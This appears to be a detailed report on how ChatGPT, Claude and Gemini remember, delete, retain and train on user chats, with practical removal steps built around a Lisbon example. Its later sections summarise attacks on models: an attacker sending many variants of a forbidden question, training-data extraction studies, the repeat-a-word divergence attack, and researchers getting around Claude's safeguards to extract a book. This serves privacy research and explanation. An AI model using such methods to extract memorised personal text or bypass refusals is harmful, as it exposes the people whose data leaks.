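| Gemini, saved instructions | The instruction stays | The chat stays, and Gemini can look it up | October 2026 |

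The table covers only what the assistant can use, since the companies keep some deleted items on their servers for longer.

### ChatGPT

In the older version of ChatGPT's memory, the Lisbon chat and the saved memory "User is moving to Lisbon in May" are separate records, so deleting the chat doesn't delete the memory. The deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and even support staff can't restore it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (late 2026). If the user asks a week later for ideas for a weekend in June, ChatGPT may still suggest beaches near Lisbon, and the user can no longer look back at the chat to see why.

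If the user deletes only the memory, ChatGPT can no longer use it to personalize replies, but past conversations still mention Lisbon. ChatGPT can find the fact there if "Reference chat history" is on. If the setting is off, the old chat should affect replies only if the user reopens and continues it.

OpenAI states that saved memories survive when the user deletes a chat, but it doesn't say whether the same is true of the newer memory summary. Information from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful, so Lisbon might drop out of the summary some time after the user deletes the chat. But OpenAI's instructions list the summary and the chats as separate places to clear, so clearing both is safest.

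Choosing "Don't mention this again" or telling ChatGPT in a conversation not to use a fact doesn't delete the source of the fact, so neither will help someone who wants the fact gone. These options are useful for someone who wants to keep a long conversation about a bereavement but doesn't want it to come up while planning a dinner.

Uploaded files are easy to overlook. If the user uploaded a Lisbon rental contract, ChatGPT may have saved it to the account's Library or Space, which both store files. Deleting the chat doesn't delete that copy. A file in a project stays until the user deletes the file or the project. A file that someone uploaded as knowledge for a custom GPT stays until they delete the whole GPT.

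A remembered fact can also come from a connected app. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading the flight confirmation again, but details from the email remain in any past conversation that used them.

To remove Lisbon from everything ChatGPT can read, a user would:

1. Open Sources under a reply that mentions Lisbon and note each chat, file and email there. Search the chat history for "Lisbon" as well, because Sources can be incomplete.
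2. Delete every chat that contains the fact, including archived ones.
3. Delete any file that contains it from Library or Space and from projects, and delete any custom GPT that has it in a knowledge file.
4. Delete the email or document in the connected app, or disconnect the app.
5. Check the custom instructions. OpenAI's list of places to clear leaves them out, although ChatGPT's memory can draw on them.
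6. Delete the fact from the saved memories and the memory summary. On an account that can switch between the two versions, it makes sense to look in both.

OpenAI warns that deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through its systems but doesn't say how long. ChatGPT may still mention Lisbon an hour later even if the user didn't miss anything.

### Claude

Claude's current memory might put the Lisbon move in a topic about the user's home. If the user deletes the chat, that entry stays, and Claude can use it in the next conversation. As of November 2026, Anthropic states this and tells users to delete the entry separately.

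The effect of deleting only the entry depends on the user's plan. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats, so a request such as "Let's continue where we left off with the flat" may bring Lisbon back into the conversation. If memory is on, Claude could presumably then save it again. Free plans don't include chat search, so Claude should have no way to bring the fact from the old chat into a new one.

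The same fact may be in several entries, including those in project memories. Claude also shares its memory with Cowork, a feature for handing Claude whole tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. The entry about Lisbon may have come from a Cowork request to compare removal companies, which never appeared as an ordinary chat.

Claude can search for the chats a remembered fact came from, but each search covers either the chats outside projects or the chats inside one project. For example, someone who asks about Lisbon in an ordinary chat won't find a conversation about it in a project called "Moving house".

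The full removal in Claude goes like this:

1. On a paid plan, ask "What did we discuss about Lisbon?" in an ordinary chat, and again inside each project where it might have come up. The citations link to the original chats and offer the option to delete them. On a free plan, look through the history by hand.
2. Delete those chats, along with the chats in which you asked the question.
3. Remove any project file that contains the fact.
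4. Open Topics in the settings and edit or delete each entry that mentions Lisbon.
5. Check the memory of each relevant project.

Users can delete individual entries only while memory is on, so someone who has paused it may have to turn it back on first.

### Why deleting a Claude chat is no longer enough

Under Claude's older memory, deleting a chat was enough to delete a fact remembered from it. Claude summarized each conversation and also wrote a daily overview of the whole history. Deleting a conversation also deleted its summary, and the overview changed to match.

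Anthropic doesn't explain why the rule changed, but the two designs suggest a reason. If the software rebuilt the overview each day from the chats that still existed, deleting the Lisbon chat would have kept Lisbon out of the next version, without the software having to find and remove it.

Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude rebuilds the newer memory's entries from chat history, so an entry would stay until Claude or the user changes it. For chat deletion to work as before, the software would have to record which conversation each part of an entry came from.

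That record could get complicated. For example, a topic might read "Moving to Lisbon in May, wants two bedrooms, has a dog", with each detail from a different chat. If the user deletes the chat that mentioned the move, the software should remove that detail but keep the one about the dog. It is less clear whether it should keep the two bedrooms, since the user may have wanted them only for the Lisbon flat. If the user has also edited the entry by hand, part of it no longer comes from any chat.

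Restoring the older behaviour is still possible. Where an employer sets a retention period, Claude's software can already remove part of an outdated entry and leave the rest, so it must keep some information about how old each part is. Anthropic could presumably record where each part came from in a similar way, though this would take extra work that the older design apparently didn't need.

The older memory also had a weakness, because deleting a chat removed a fact completely only if no other chat mentioned it. If Lisbon also came up in a second chat, the next overview could take it from there, so the user had to find and delete every chat that mentioned it.

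People who learned the old rule may not notice the change, because deleting a chat still removes it and the memory entry is on a different page.

### Gemini

According to Google, users can stop Gemini from personalizing replies with information from a past chat by deleting that chat. Google also deletes saved activity, including chats, after 18 months by default. Users can change this period to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. ChatGPT keeps chats on personal accounts until the user deletes them.

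Google gave this instruction in August 2026, before Gemini users had a Memory summary to look at. By late October, Google had added to the same page that users could edit or delete the summary's contents, but it did not specify whether deleting the chat also removes a line about Lisbon from the summary. After deleting the chat, the user should check the summary and remove the line if it is still there.

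The user can edit the summary with the pen icon or type a request such as "Remove the fact that I am moving to Lisbon" into a text box. HelenTech reports that Gemini may ask what the user means if the request is vague. This is useful if, for example, the summary mentions Lisbon as both a future home and a past holiday.

If the user removes only the line in the summary, Gemini can still look up the old chat, since Google says users can ask about past chats by topic or date. Gemini could presumably recreate the line from the saved chat too. Ellis's test with the two cats doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the number would have come back a week later.

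Saved instructions stay until the user deletes them, whatever happens to the chat, so the user's exact words may matter. Writing "Remember that I am moving to Lisbon" instead of just "I am moving to Lisbon in May" may create a saved instruction. Google says on its older help page that such requests go into the saved information in the settings. Ellis also asked Gemini to remember the cats, and they appeared in the Memory summary, so it is worth checking both places.

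The remembered fact may also come from a spoken conversation in which the user said "Lisbon" without ever typing it. According to Google, Gemini's voice mode, Gemini Live, can leave transcripts, audio, files and shared video in Gemini Apps Activity.

Deleting a fact takes longer when it comes from a connected app. If the user deletes a flight confirmation from Gmail, Gemini's replies may not reflect the deletion for days, and Google doesn't say exactly how long. Any chat in which Gemini mentioned the flight still contains that information.

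Information can also be saved outside Gemini chats. If Gemini added the move to the user's calendar, the event stays there after the user deletes the chat, and Gemini can read it again if the calendar is connected. Source files that the user added to a notebook stay in Gemini Notebook, a separate service. Gemini's Tasks feature, which uses a remote browser and computer to carry out jobs, can keep files containing personal details. Deleting the activity doesn't affect those files, which have their own controls in the Task settings.

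For Gemini the steps are:

1. Find the chats, including spoken ones, in Gemini Apps Activity and delete each one that contains the fact.
2. Delete the email, photo, document or calendar event in the connected app. Disconnect the app if Gemini should stop reading it altogether.
3. Delete any saved instruction that mentions Lisbon, and check the instructions in any Gems.
4. Remove any copy from notebooks and from the files in the Task settings.
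5. Open the Memory summary, if the account has one, and delete the fact there.
6. Look again after several days if the fact came from a connected app.

Ellis points out that Gemini has no single button for deleting its whole memory. To clear everything, the user has to turn off Memory, delete all chats and turn off Keep Activity. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" and Claude's "Reset memory" are quicker, but both leave the chats in place.

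### How a deleted fact comes back

When an assistant uses a remembered fact in a reply, it copies that fact into the new chat. If a user asked ChatGPT about dentists in March and it recommended three in Lisbon because of the saved memory, that chat now contains "Lisbon" even though the user never typed it there. Someone who deletes the saved memory and the phone-contract chat where the fact first appeared may still miss the dentist chat. The longer a memory has been in use, the more chats are likely to contain the fact, which is a reason to search the whole history for "Lisbon" instead of looking only for the original chat.

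ChatGPT and Claude both accept requests in conversation to forget something, but the request itself, such as "Forget that I am moving to Lisbon", then stays in a saved chat. To avoid this, users can delete the item in the settings, or make the request in a chat and then delete that chat. Making the request in a temporary chat doesn't work in ChatGPT, because temporary chats can't update memories.

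It is better to delete the memory last, after using it and any source links to find and delete the chats that contain the fact. If the user deletes the memory first, the assistant may recreate it from chats that haven't been deleted yet. The risk is highest with ChatGPT, because it updates its newer memory from the chat history in the background.

Correcting a memory sometimes works better than deleting it. If a user's planned move to Lisbon falls through and they delete only the memory, the plan is still in their old chats. The assistant could read one of them and start recommending Portuguese phone companies again. A corrected memory, such as "No longer moving to Lisbon", at least contradicts the old chats. This helps someone who is tired of bad recommendations, but not someone with a privacy concern, because the word "Lisbon" stays in the account.

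Users may also have copied the fact to another company's assistant. Claude has an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants and exporting its own. Gemini can import both memories and chats, which Google saves with the rest of the user's activity. After an import, each account has a separate copy, so deleting the fact from ChatGPT won't remove it from Claude or Gemini.

### Should deleting a chat delete its memories?

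With cascading deletion, as in Claude's older summary, a remembered fact lasts as long as any remaining source supports it. With independent deletion, as in ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's topics, it lasts until someone deletes the memory itself.

Cascading deletion can remove too much. A user who clears out a year of old chats might also unintentionally delete the assistant's memory that they write in British English, that their daughter is called Ana, or that they have already tried the obvious fixes for a broken boiler. They may not notice until the assistant gets something wrong. Restating one fact is easy, but rebuilding months of background on a project is tedious.

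When chats and memories are deleted separately, a fact can remain in memory after the user deletes the chat to get rid of it. Suppose someone asks for help with a resignation letter, deletes the chat and later shares their screen with their manager. If the assistant then offers to fit a task around their "last month in the job", the manager will see it, and correcting the assistant won't undo that.

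This second error seems worse to me than the first in most cases, and harder to spot. When a fact is missing, the user gets a less helpful answer and can correct it. A fact that survives deletion may go unnoticed for months, because the user deleted it and has reason to believe it is gone.

People's expectations depend partly on how the memory was created. Someone who tells an assistant "Remember that I'm vegetarian" has asked it to keep the fact and probably doesn't care about the chat, so deleting the chat and the memory separately suits them well. But ChatGPT saves most memories without an explicit request, and the user may not know that such a memory exists, let alone that they have to delete it separately.

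Under a sensible rule, facts that the user explicitly asked the assistant to remember would stay until the user deleted them, and facts that the assistant picked up by itself would be deleted along with their last source. Google's written rules for Gemini come closest to this, since saved instructions stay and deleting a chat stops Gemini from using what it learned there. It is still unclear how closely the Memory summary follows those rules.

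When a user deletes the Lisbon chat, the assistant could also show the memories that came from it and offer to delete them. This looks feasible for ChatGPT's saved memories, because Dash and colleagues could trace each one to a message using only exported conversations. It would be harder for a summary that blends many chats, or for a Claude topic that has changed several times. Even then, a warning that memories from the chat may remain would help users avoid the most common mistake, which is assuming that deleting a chat deletes its memories.

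## What stays on the company's servers after deletion

When a user deletes the chat about moving to Lisbon, it disappears from the history at once, but the company still has the text. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase a deleted chat from their systems within 30 days. Google generally takes about two months, and its backups can hold the text for up to six months. A few copies can last for years whatever the user does, usually because a human reviewer read the chat or safety software flagged it.

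| Personal accounts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | About two months; up to six in backups | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days by default |
| De-identified copy | No period given | Up to three years, for chats that people reviewed | Up to five years, if the user allows training |
| Chat flagged for breaking the rules | No period given | No period given | Up to two years |
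| As of | Late 2026 | August 2026 (deletion and backup times from an undated policy) | Undated pages |

The retention period for a deleted chat starts when the user deletes it. If someone asks ChatGPT about Lisbon in January 2025 and deletes the chat in December 2026, OpenAI will have held the text for almost two years before the 30 days begin. Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months, which limits how long Google holds them if the user never clears their history.

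### Exceptions to the usual periods

OpenAI makes two exceptions to its 30-day deletion period. It may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and it does not delete a copy that it had already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in June, applies the second exception to users who allow OpenAI to train on their content, so someone who has always had the training setting off may have no such copy. But the policy also lets OpenAI de-identify personal data for research and to analyse how people use its services, and it does not mention the training setting there, so turning the setting off may not prevent every de-identified copy.

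The security exception covers content or accounts that OpenAI has banned for breaking its rules. The legal exception applies in cases such as a subpoena and lasts as long as the legal duty does. OpenAI also keeps a record of each request to erase personal data to show that it complied.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the scores they gave it for up to seven years. Deleting the chat presumably doesn't shorten either period. Automated systems make mistakes, so they could conceivably flag a question about taking strong prescription painkillers to Portugal.

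Incognito chats in Claude stay on the servers for 30 days by default, or longer if an Enterprise customer has chosen that. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* also says that Claude does not use existing memories in these chats, which Anthropic's memory page leaves unclear. Claude can still see the user's personal preferences and custom styles.

Google keeps temporary chats, and chats held while Keep Activity is off, for 72 hours, the shortest period of the three companies. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of such a chat as context for its replies. The 72-hour limit may not last, since McNeal reported in November that Google was extending it to about two months for people who turn off the new History setting.

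Sending feedback can undo much of this protection. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off sends feedback, Google collects it along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Reviewers may read all of it, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Anthropic keeps feedback and associated data for five years. Someone who has just discussed a medical problem would do better not to press the thumbs-down button.

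### The Lisbon chat from day 0 to year 3

Suppose the user has the Lisbon conversation in an ordinary chat and deletes it a week later. Times in the table start from the deletion. The last column covers the case where a reviewer working for Google picked the chat during that week.

| Time since deletion | ChatGPT or Claude, ordinary chat | Gemini, ordinary chat | Gemini, chat picked for review |
|---|---|---|---|
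| Day 0 | Gone from the history, still on the servers | Gone from the history, still on the servers | Gone from the history; the original and the reviewed copy both exist |
| Day 3 | May still be on the servers | Still on the servers | Both exist |
| Day 30 | The company should have erased it | Google may still be erasing it | The reviewed copy remains; Google may still be erasing the original |
| Year 3 | Nothing, unless an exception applies | Nothing, unless an exception applies | The reviewed copy is at or near the end of its period |

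Gemini keeps a temporary chat for 72 hours. A temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude can stay on the servers for up to 30 days, as long as an ordinary chat that the user deletes straight away. The benefit of these modes is that they keep the text out of memory, the visible history and training.

Deleting a chat after it has been reviewed doesn't remove the reviewed copy. Google has already disconnected that copy from the user's account and keeps it with related information, such as the user's language, device type and location. The user has no obvious way to find out whether a reviewer picked the chat. Deleting a chat quickly can help only if no reviewer has picked it yet.

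Claude's flagged chats would fall between these cases. The text of a flagged Lisbon chat could still be on Anthropic's servers at the end of year 2. By year 3, only the scores should remain.

### Why the companies do not erase a chat at once

Part of the delay protects people from mistakes, both their own and the company's. Google's retention policy, which covers all its services, often allows up to a month to recover data that someone removed by accident. Google may also have to check a storage system several times to confirm that nothing is left, and outages or software bugs can slow this down.

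The first of these reasons doesn't apply to ChatGPT, because nobody can restore a deleted chat for a user. OpenAI keeps the chat for those 30 days for its own use.

Backups further delay full deletion, because deleting a chat from the live system does not change earlier copies. Engineers would have to open and rewrite every backup to remove one conversation, and a mistake could damage the copy the company needs after a failure. Letting old backups expire is simpler. Google's encrypted backups can hold deleted data for up to six months. OpenAI mentions backups of files that workplace customers save in ChatGPT's Library, and may keep those backups for up to 30 days after the file is deleted or expires.

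The companies also check recent conversations for abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes attacks that can't be detected from a single request. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping the model will answer one. Each version looks like an odd question on its own. Anthropic argued that it had to keep them for a while so that software could compare them and find the pattern.

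This is a good reason to keep some data for some time, but it doesn't show that the company has to hold it for 30 days. Anthropic made the argument in June 2026, when it began requiring 30-day retention from business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing but wanted its most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported in September that the company had dropped the requirement after talking to more than 100 businesses. Anthropic's replacement system will store the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the newer Fable 5.1 model with no retention.

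Personal accounts were never part of that dispute, and their 30-day retention period did not change. Businesses got an alternative because they refused to use the models without one, and individual users have much less bargaining power. A bank can also run its own data store for monitoring, which would be a lot to ask of an individual. But Google also uses its 72-hour copies to protect people from abuse, so a company can evidently do some of this monitoring with a much shorter retention period, though it may miss slower attacks.

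### What a court filing revealed about OpenAI's storage

Help pages describe how long a company keeps data but rarely how it stores it. Some details of how OpenAI stores ChatGPT data became public on 9 July 2026, in a filing in the copyright lawsuit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against the company. In the filing, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for how it had handled evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

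Their account calls for some caution because they were arguing for sanctions and relied heavily on the testimony of an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, which was largely redacted in the public documents, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In August OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI misled the court and destroyed evidence, and less about how OpenAI's storage is described. Some of that description comes from OpenAI's own statements.

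According to the publishers, OpenAI first saves its output logs, the records of ChatGPT conversations, in searchable "30-day tables", then either deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court in May that the company keeps even material marked for deletion for 30 days "so that we can go back". OpenAI's help pages give the same period.

Compressing a log makes it smaller and, the publishers say, unsearchable, but the text still exists. In a 2025 sworn statement, Monaco described how OpenAI could produce a sample of old conversations by retrieving them from storage, decompressing them and then de-identifying them. Users can open a year-old chat in the app without any of this work, so the app presumably reads from a separate copy.

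If the user deletes the Lisbon chat after a year, its log is probably in compressed storage by then, and OpenAI has to remove it from there too. The publishers' complaints are some of the best available evidence that it does. The publishers allege misconduct, saying that OpenAI destroyed billions of logs, including those of chats that users had deleted, and that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for a sample had to be replaced because of OpenAI's continuing deletions. OpenAI has told the court that it can't recover what it deleted.

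The filing also describes copies outside this process. According to the publishers, OpenAI had compiled a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations by June 2023 and had another set of 10 million. They say it used both in Project Giraffe, an internal study of how ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text. They also say OpenAI had already de-identified both sets and built tools to remove personal information from them.

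OpenAI did not deny having such copies. It told the court that they were not a new source of data, because every conversation in them had also been in the logs it drew the 20 million from. So a single chat could exist both as a log and as a de-identified copy in a research set.

It isn't known whether the 78 million chats include any that users later deleted. OpenAI's present rules would let it keep a copy of a deleted chat if it had de-identified the chat before the deletion. But the public parts of the filing don't show that OpenAI kept any such copies, and the set may also have lost some conversations over time.

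The set of 78 million gives some idea of how long a de-identified copy can last, which OpenAI's policies don't specify. In May 2026, almost three years after assembling the set, OpenAI told the publishers that the set had been available for them to inspect since April 2025. OpenAI might have deleted it much earlier if The New York Times hadn't sued in December 2023, because a company in a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence.

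### How much protection de-identification gives

De-identifying a chat can involve two steps. The company can cut the chat's link to the account, so that the record no longer includes an email address or user number. It can also search the text for names, phone numbers and similar details and remove them. A company may do the first step thoroughly but the second only partly or not at all.

Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews a chat for training, and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data, according to the company's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Only a small number of staff involved in training have access. Anthropic may also use chats flagged by its safety systems for safety research.

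Even careful filtering has a limit, because ordinary facts can identify someone when combined. Suppose the Lisbon chat contains no names, but the user mentions being a vet, having twins and moving in May. To use invented numbers, if 12,000 people move to Lisbon in a year, about 1,000 might move in May. If one in 500 of them is a vet, that leaves two people, and probably only one has twins. Software that searches for names and phone numbers would miss all of these facts. A stranger might not know who the vet is, but a neighbour or colleague could recognise the person at once.

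Removing more of the text reduces this risk but makes the copy less useful. In December 2025 OpenAI gave the publishers the sample of 20 million chats after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per chat. The judge called the result "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust" and supplied a version with fewer of them in January. OpenAI was opposing the publishers in court and may have had other reasons to redact heavily, so the episode doesn't show how much redaction privacy requires. But removing too much can leave the text unfit for its purpose, so a set meant for research or training will usually keep more of it.

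When the court ordered OpenAI to hand over the same 20 million de-identified chats, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order would still disproportionately affect its users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument, finding that OpenAI had failed to show a risk to users, given that the chats were de-identified and covered by a protective order.

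OpenAI's objection is hard to reconcile with its retention rules, which let it keep a de-identified copy after the user deletes the original. If such a copy can still affect the user's privacy, the user has a reason to want it deleted too. OpenAI could answer that a copy is safer on its own servers than with opposing lawyers, which is partly right because the harm a copy can do depends on who can read it. The judge also relied on de-identification combined with a legal restriction on what the publishers could do with the chats.

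For copies it keeps itself, OpenAI promises in its European policy not to try to re-identify the data "unless required by law". This is a useful limit on OpenAI's staff, but it doesn't bind anyone who steals the data, and it allows re-identification if a court or government requires it.

Giving users a way to delete these copies would be difficult. When the user deletes the Lisbon chat, the company could search its de-identified sets for the same text and remove any match. The publishers say OpenAI already had tools for searching tens of millions of de-identified chats, so this may be feasible, at least where redactions haven't changed the text too much. But finding a match would briefly connect the copy to the account again, which de-identification is supposed to prevent. The company could instead keep a hidden link between the account and the copy so that it could delete both later, but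 anyone who obtained the link could tell whose chat it was.

A shorter retention period avoids this problem, because the company can delete every copy of a certain age without knowing who wrote it. Google sets a limit of three years, while OpenAI gives none for de-identified chats. Until these policies change, users can protect themselves best by leaving out details the assistant doesn't need. Someone comparing phone contracts has to mention Portugal, but not the twins, the job or the month of the move.

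## Keeping chats out of training, and the limits of removal from a trained model

Once a company has trained a model on the chat about Lisbon, neither the user nor the company has a practical way to remove it. The setting that keeps chats out of the training set beforehand is therefore the control that matters. On personal accounts, ChatGPT and Claude chats can be used for training unless the user opts out, and Gemini chats could be too under the default Google described in July 2026. On business accounts, none of the three companies trains on chats by default.

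| Account | Where the choice is | Default | Does feedback override it? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Data controls > Improve the model for everyone | Training on | Yes, for the whole conversation | Late 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare | The organisation has to opt in | Training off | OpenAI does not specify | Late 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Privacy > Help Improve Claude | Training on unless the user opts out; new users choose at sign-up | Yes, for the whole conversation | September 2026 |
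| Claude Team, Enterprise | The organisation has to allow it | Training off | Yes, unless an owner disables ratings | Undated |
| Gemini, personal | Gemini Apps Activity > Keep Activity | On for adults in July 2026 | Yes, with the last 24 hours of chats | October 2026 |
| Gemini, Google Workspace | The organisation has to give permission | Training off | Not for the models behind Workspace | May 2026 |

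The type of account determines which row applies, whatever the chat is about. If an employee pastes a client's contract into a personal ChatGPT account, the default for personal accounts applies.

Turning training off doesn't delete or hide anything. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay in the history, and archiving a chat doesn't affect whether OpenAI can train on it. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their training choice applies only in that browser. Gemini users have had to give up their chat history to keep new chats out of training. Google's New History setting, reported in November, is meant to let them keep their history while opting out of training.

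### Memories, connected apps and imports

The training setting on personal ChatGPT accounts covers remembered information as well as chats, so if a user deletes the Lisbon chat but keeps the saved memory, OpenAI may still train on that memory. Google says it also uses Gemini's chat summaries and personalised insights for its generative AI models. Anthropic is less clear, because the consumer version of its article *Is my data used for model training?* covers the entire conversation, with any custom styles and preferences, but does not mention memory entries. However, if Claude uses an entry in a reply, the fact becomes part of that conversation.

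Connected apps are treated in much the same way. Anthropic doesn't train on raw content from a connector such as Google Drive, but text that someone copies from a Drive document into the chat counts as chat. For Gemini, Woodward (2026) wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library, but does train on things like prompts and replies after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps* is broader and lists training generative AI models among the uses of data from connected apps. The two statements may be compatible, since a reply that quotes a flight confirmation is both a reply and data from Gmail. But a user who read only Woodward's post would probably expect more protection than the help page describes.

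As of August 2026, Google may train on memories and chats that a user imports from other assistants. Someone who kept training off in ChatGPT could therefore make those chats available for training by moving them to Gemini. Users can delete all the chats from one import together. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* does not mention training.

OpenAI has separate training controls for ChatGPT's voice mode and for the files and other context around a coding task in Codex, its coding tool. Google leaves audio, video and screen-sharing from Gemini out of training by default, although the Keep Activity setting still covers the transcripts. If the user allows training on recordings, the permission includes those already stored.

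### What can still enter training after opting out

Feedback is the easiest exception to a training opt-out to trigger by accident. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs up or thumbs down can put the entire conversation into training, even if the user has opted out. If a user explains a medical reason for moving to Lisbon and rates a phone tariff comparison twenty messages later, the medical reason can be used for training too.

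The rating buttons work differently in business accounts. Anthropic may train on conversations that a business customer's employees rate, but an owner can remove the buttons for the whole organisation. Google doesn't use Workspace feedback to train the models behind its Workspace AI features. In apps such as Docs, it collects the prompt and the reply only if the user ticks a box to share them.

Safety review is a second exception. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train the models its safety team works with, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which let approved people do more sensitive work. During sessions in one of these programmes, Daybreak, OpenAI may train on content from a personal account to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user has turned the training setting off.

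### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, did not train on chats by default. An earlier version of its privacy policy allowed training on chats only if safety systems had flagged them, the user had reported them, or the user had explicitly opted in.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) ended this for Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when they used the coding tool Claude Code. Existing users got a pop-up asking them to accept the new terms and choose whether their chats could be used for training, while new users would choose when signing up. Anyone who hadn't chosen by the deadline could not keep using Claude until they did. Business, government and education customers kept their old terms.

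Anthropic would keep users' data for five years if they agreed to training, and for the existing 30 days if they refused. It said the longer period would support model development and safety work. But users could not agree to training and choose to have their data deleted after a few months.

Reports at the time gave different dates because Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October. The law firm Goldfarb's client note, *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), gave the original date, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms the change.

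Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Everyone had to answer the question, but The Verge reported that the switch in the pop-up was already on, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. Before the change, chats were left out of training by default.

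The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats. When a user resumes a chat, Anthropic may use the entire conversation for training, so reopening a two-year-old chat about a divorce to ask one more question appears to make the old messages available as well. It is safer to ask in a new chat.

The arrangement is still in force. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the January 2026 policy with the one that took effect on 8 July. Both allow training unless the user opts out, and both keep the exceptions for flagged and reported chats. The latest version ConductAtlas had captured by late October took effect on 10 September. According to the service's machine-written summary, that version mainly changed disclosures for residents of Korea.

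### Why opting out only works forward

A company trains a model on a fixed set of text, not continuously on each message as it arrives. In outline, it collects text it is allowed to use, cleans it, finalizes the training set, runs the training and releases the model. Opting out changes what the company may collect for the next training set.

Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that after a user turns training off, Anthropic excludes their new chats from training and stops using their stored chats in future training runs. The data stays in runs that have already started and in models already trained. If the user had the Lisbon chat in January and opted out in April, a model whose training run began in March may carry some trace of the chat, but one whose run begins in June should not.

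OpenAI promises only that "new conversations" will stay out of training once someone opts out, and Google refers to future chats. Neither promises to exclude older chats still in the history. A ChatGPT or Gemini user who opts out late should therefore also delete any old chat they want to keep out of the next training set. Deleting a chat won't remove a copy that the company has already separated from the account.

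### What training does to a sentence

Unlike a saved memory, a sentence used in training leaves no record that the software could look up and delete. During training, the software shows the model a piece of text and has it predict each next token, a word or part of a word. It then measures how badly the model did with a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

If the model gave "Lisbon" a low probability after "I am moving to", that token adds a lot to the loss. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it:

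new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of L)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size, and the gradient is the list of those effects, one per weight. A single step can change nearly all of a model's billions of weights. Each step also averages over text from many other people, and later steps start from the weights that earlier steps produced.

By the end of training, the Lisbon chat has slightly changed many of the model's numbers, each of which also helps the model with Portuguese grammar, tax law and everything else. Even if the company had recorded the chat's original changes, subtracting them wouldn't remove its influence, because the chat also slightly altered every later training step. A model can still reproduce some of the text it learned from. OpenAI stresses that its models do not store copies of that text, which is accurate as a description of the file format.

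### How often models reproduce their training text

Researchers call this memorisation and usually test for it by checking whether a model's output matches a known document word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked 1,800 that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document.

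The 604 came from a search designed to find memorised text, so a third is not the rate in ordinary use. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation more systematically, by giving models the beginning of a training passage and checking whether they continued it exactly. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set by this measure. The rate rose with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage appeared in the data.

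ChatGPT at first seemed better protected because its training to act as a helpful assistant hid memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* by asking it to repeat a single word such as "poem" forever. After a while the model stopped repeating and produced other text, some of it copied from training data. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they verified against a large collection of web text. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained some from the training data.

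Newer models can memorise much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got Gemini 2.5 Pro to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced as much as 95.8% after the researchers got around its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

A famous novel is close to the worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. The sentence about Lisbon appears once, or a few times if the user keeps returning to the subject. The companies also try to filter out personal details before training. A stranger therefore probably has a very small chance of getting the model to produce any one ordinary chat. Text that a user pastes in repeatedly, such as a signature block with a phone number or a standard description of a medical condition, is more exposed.

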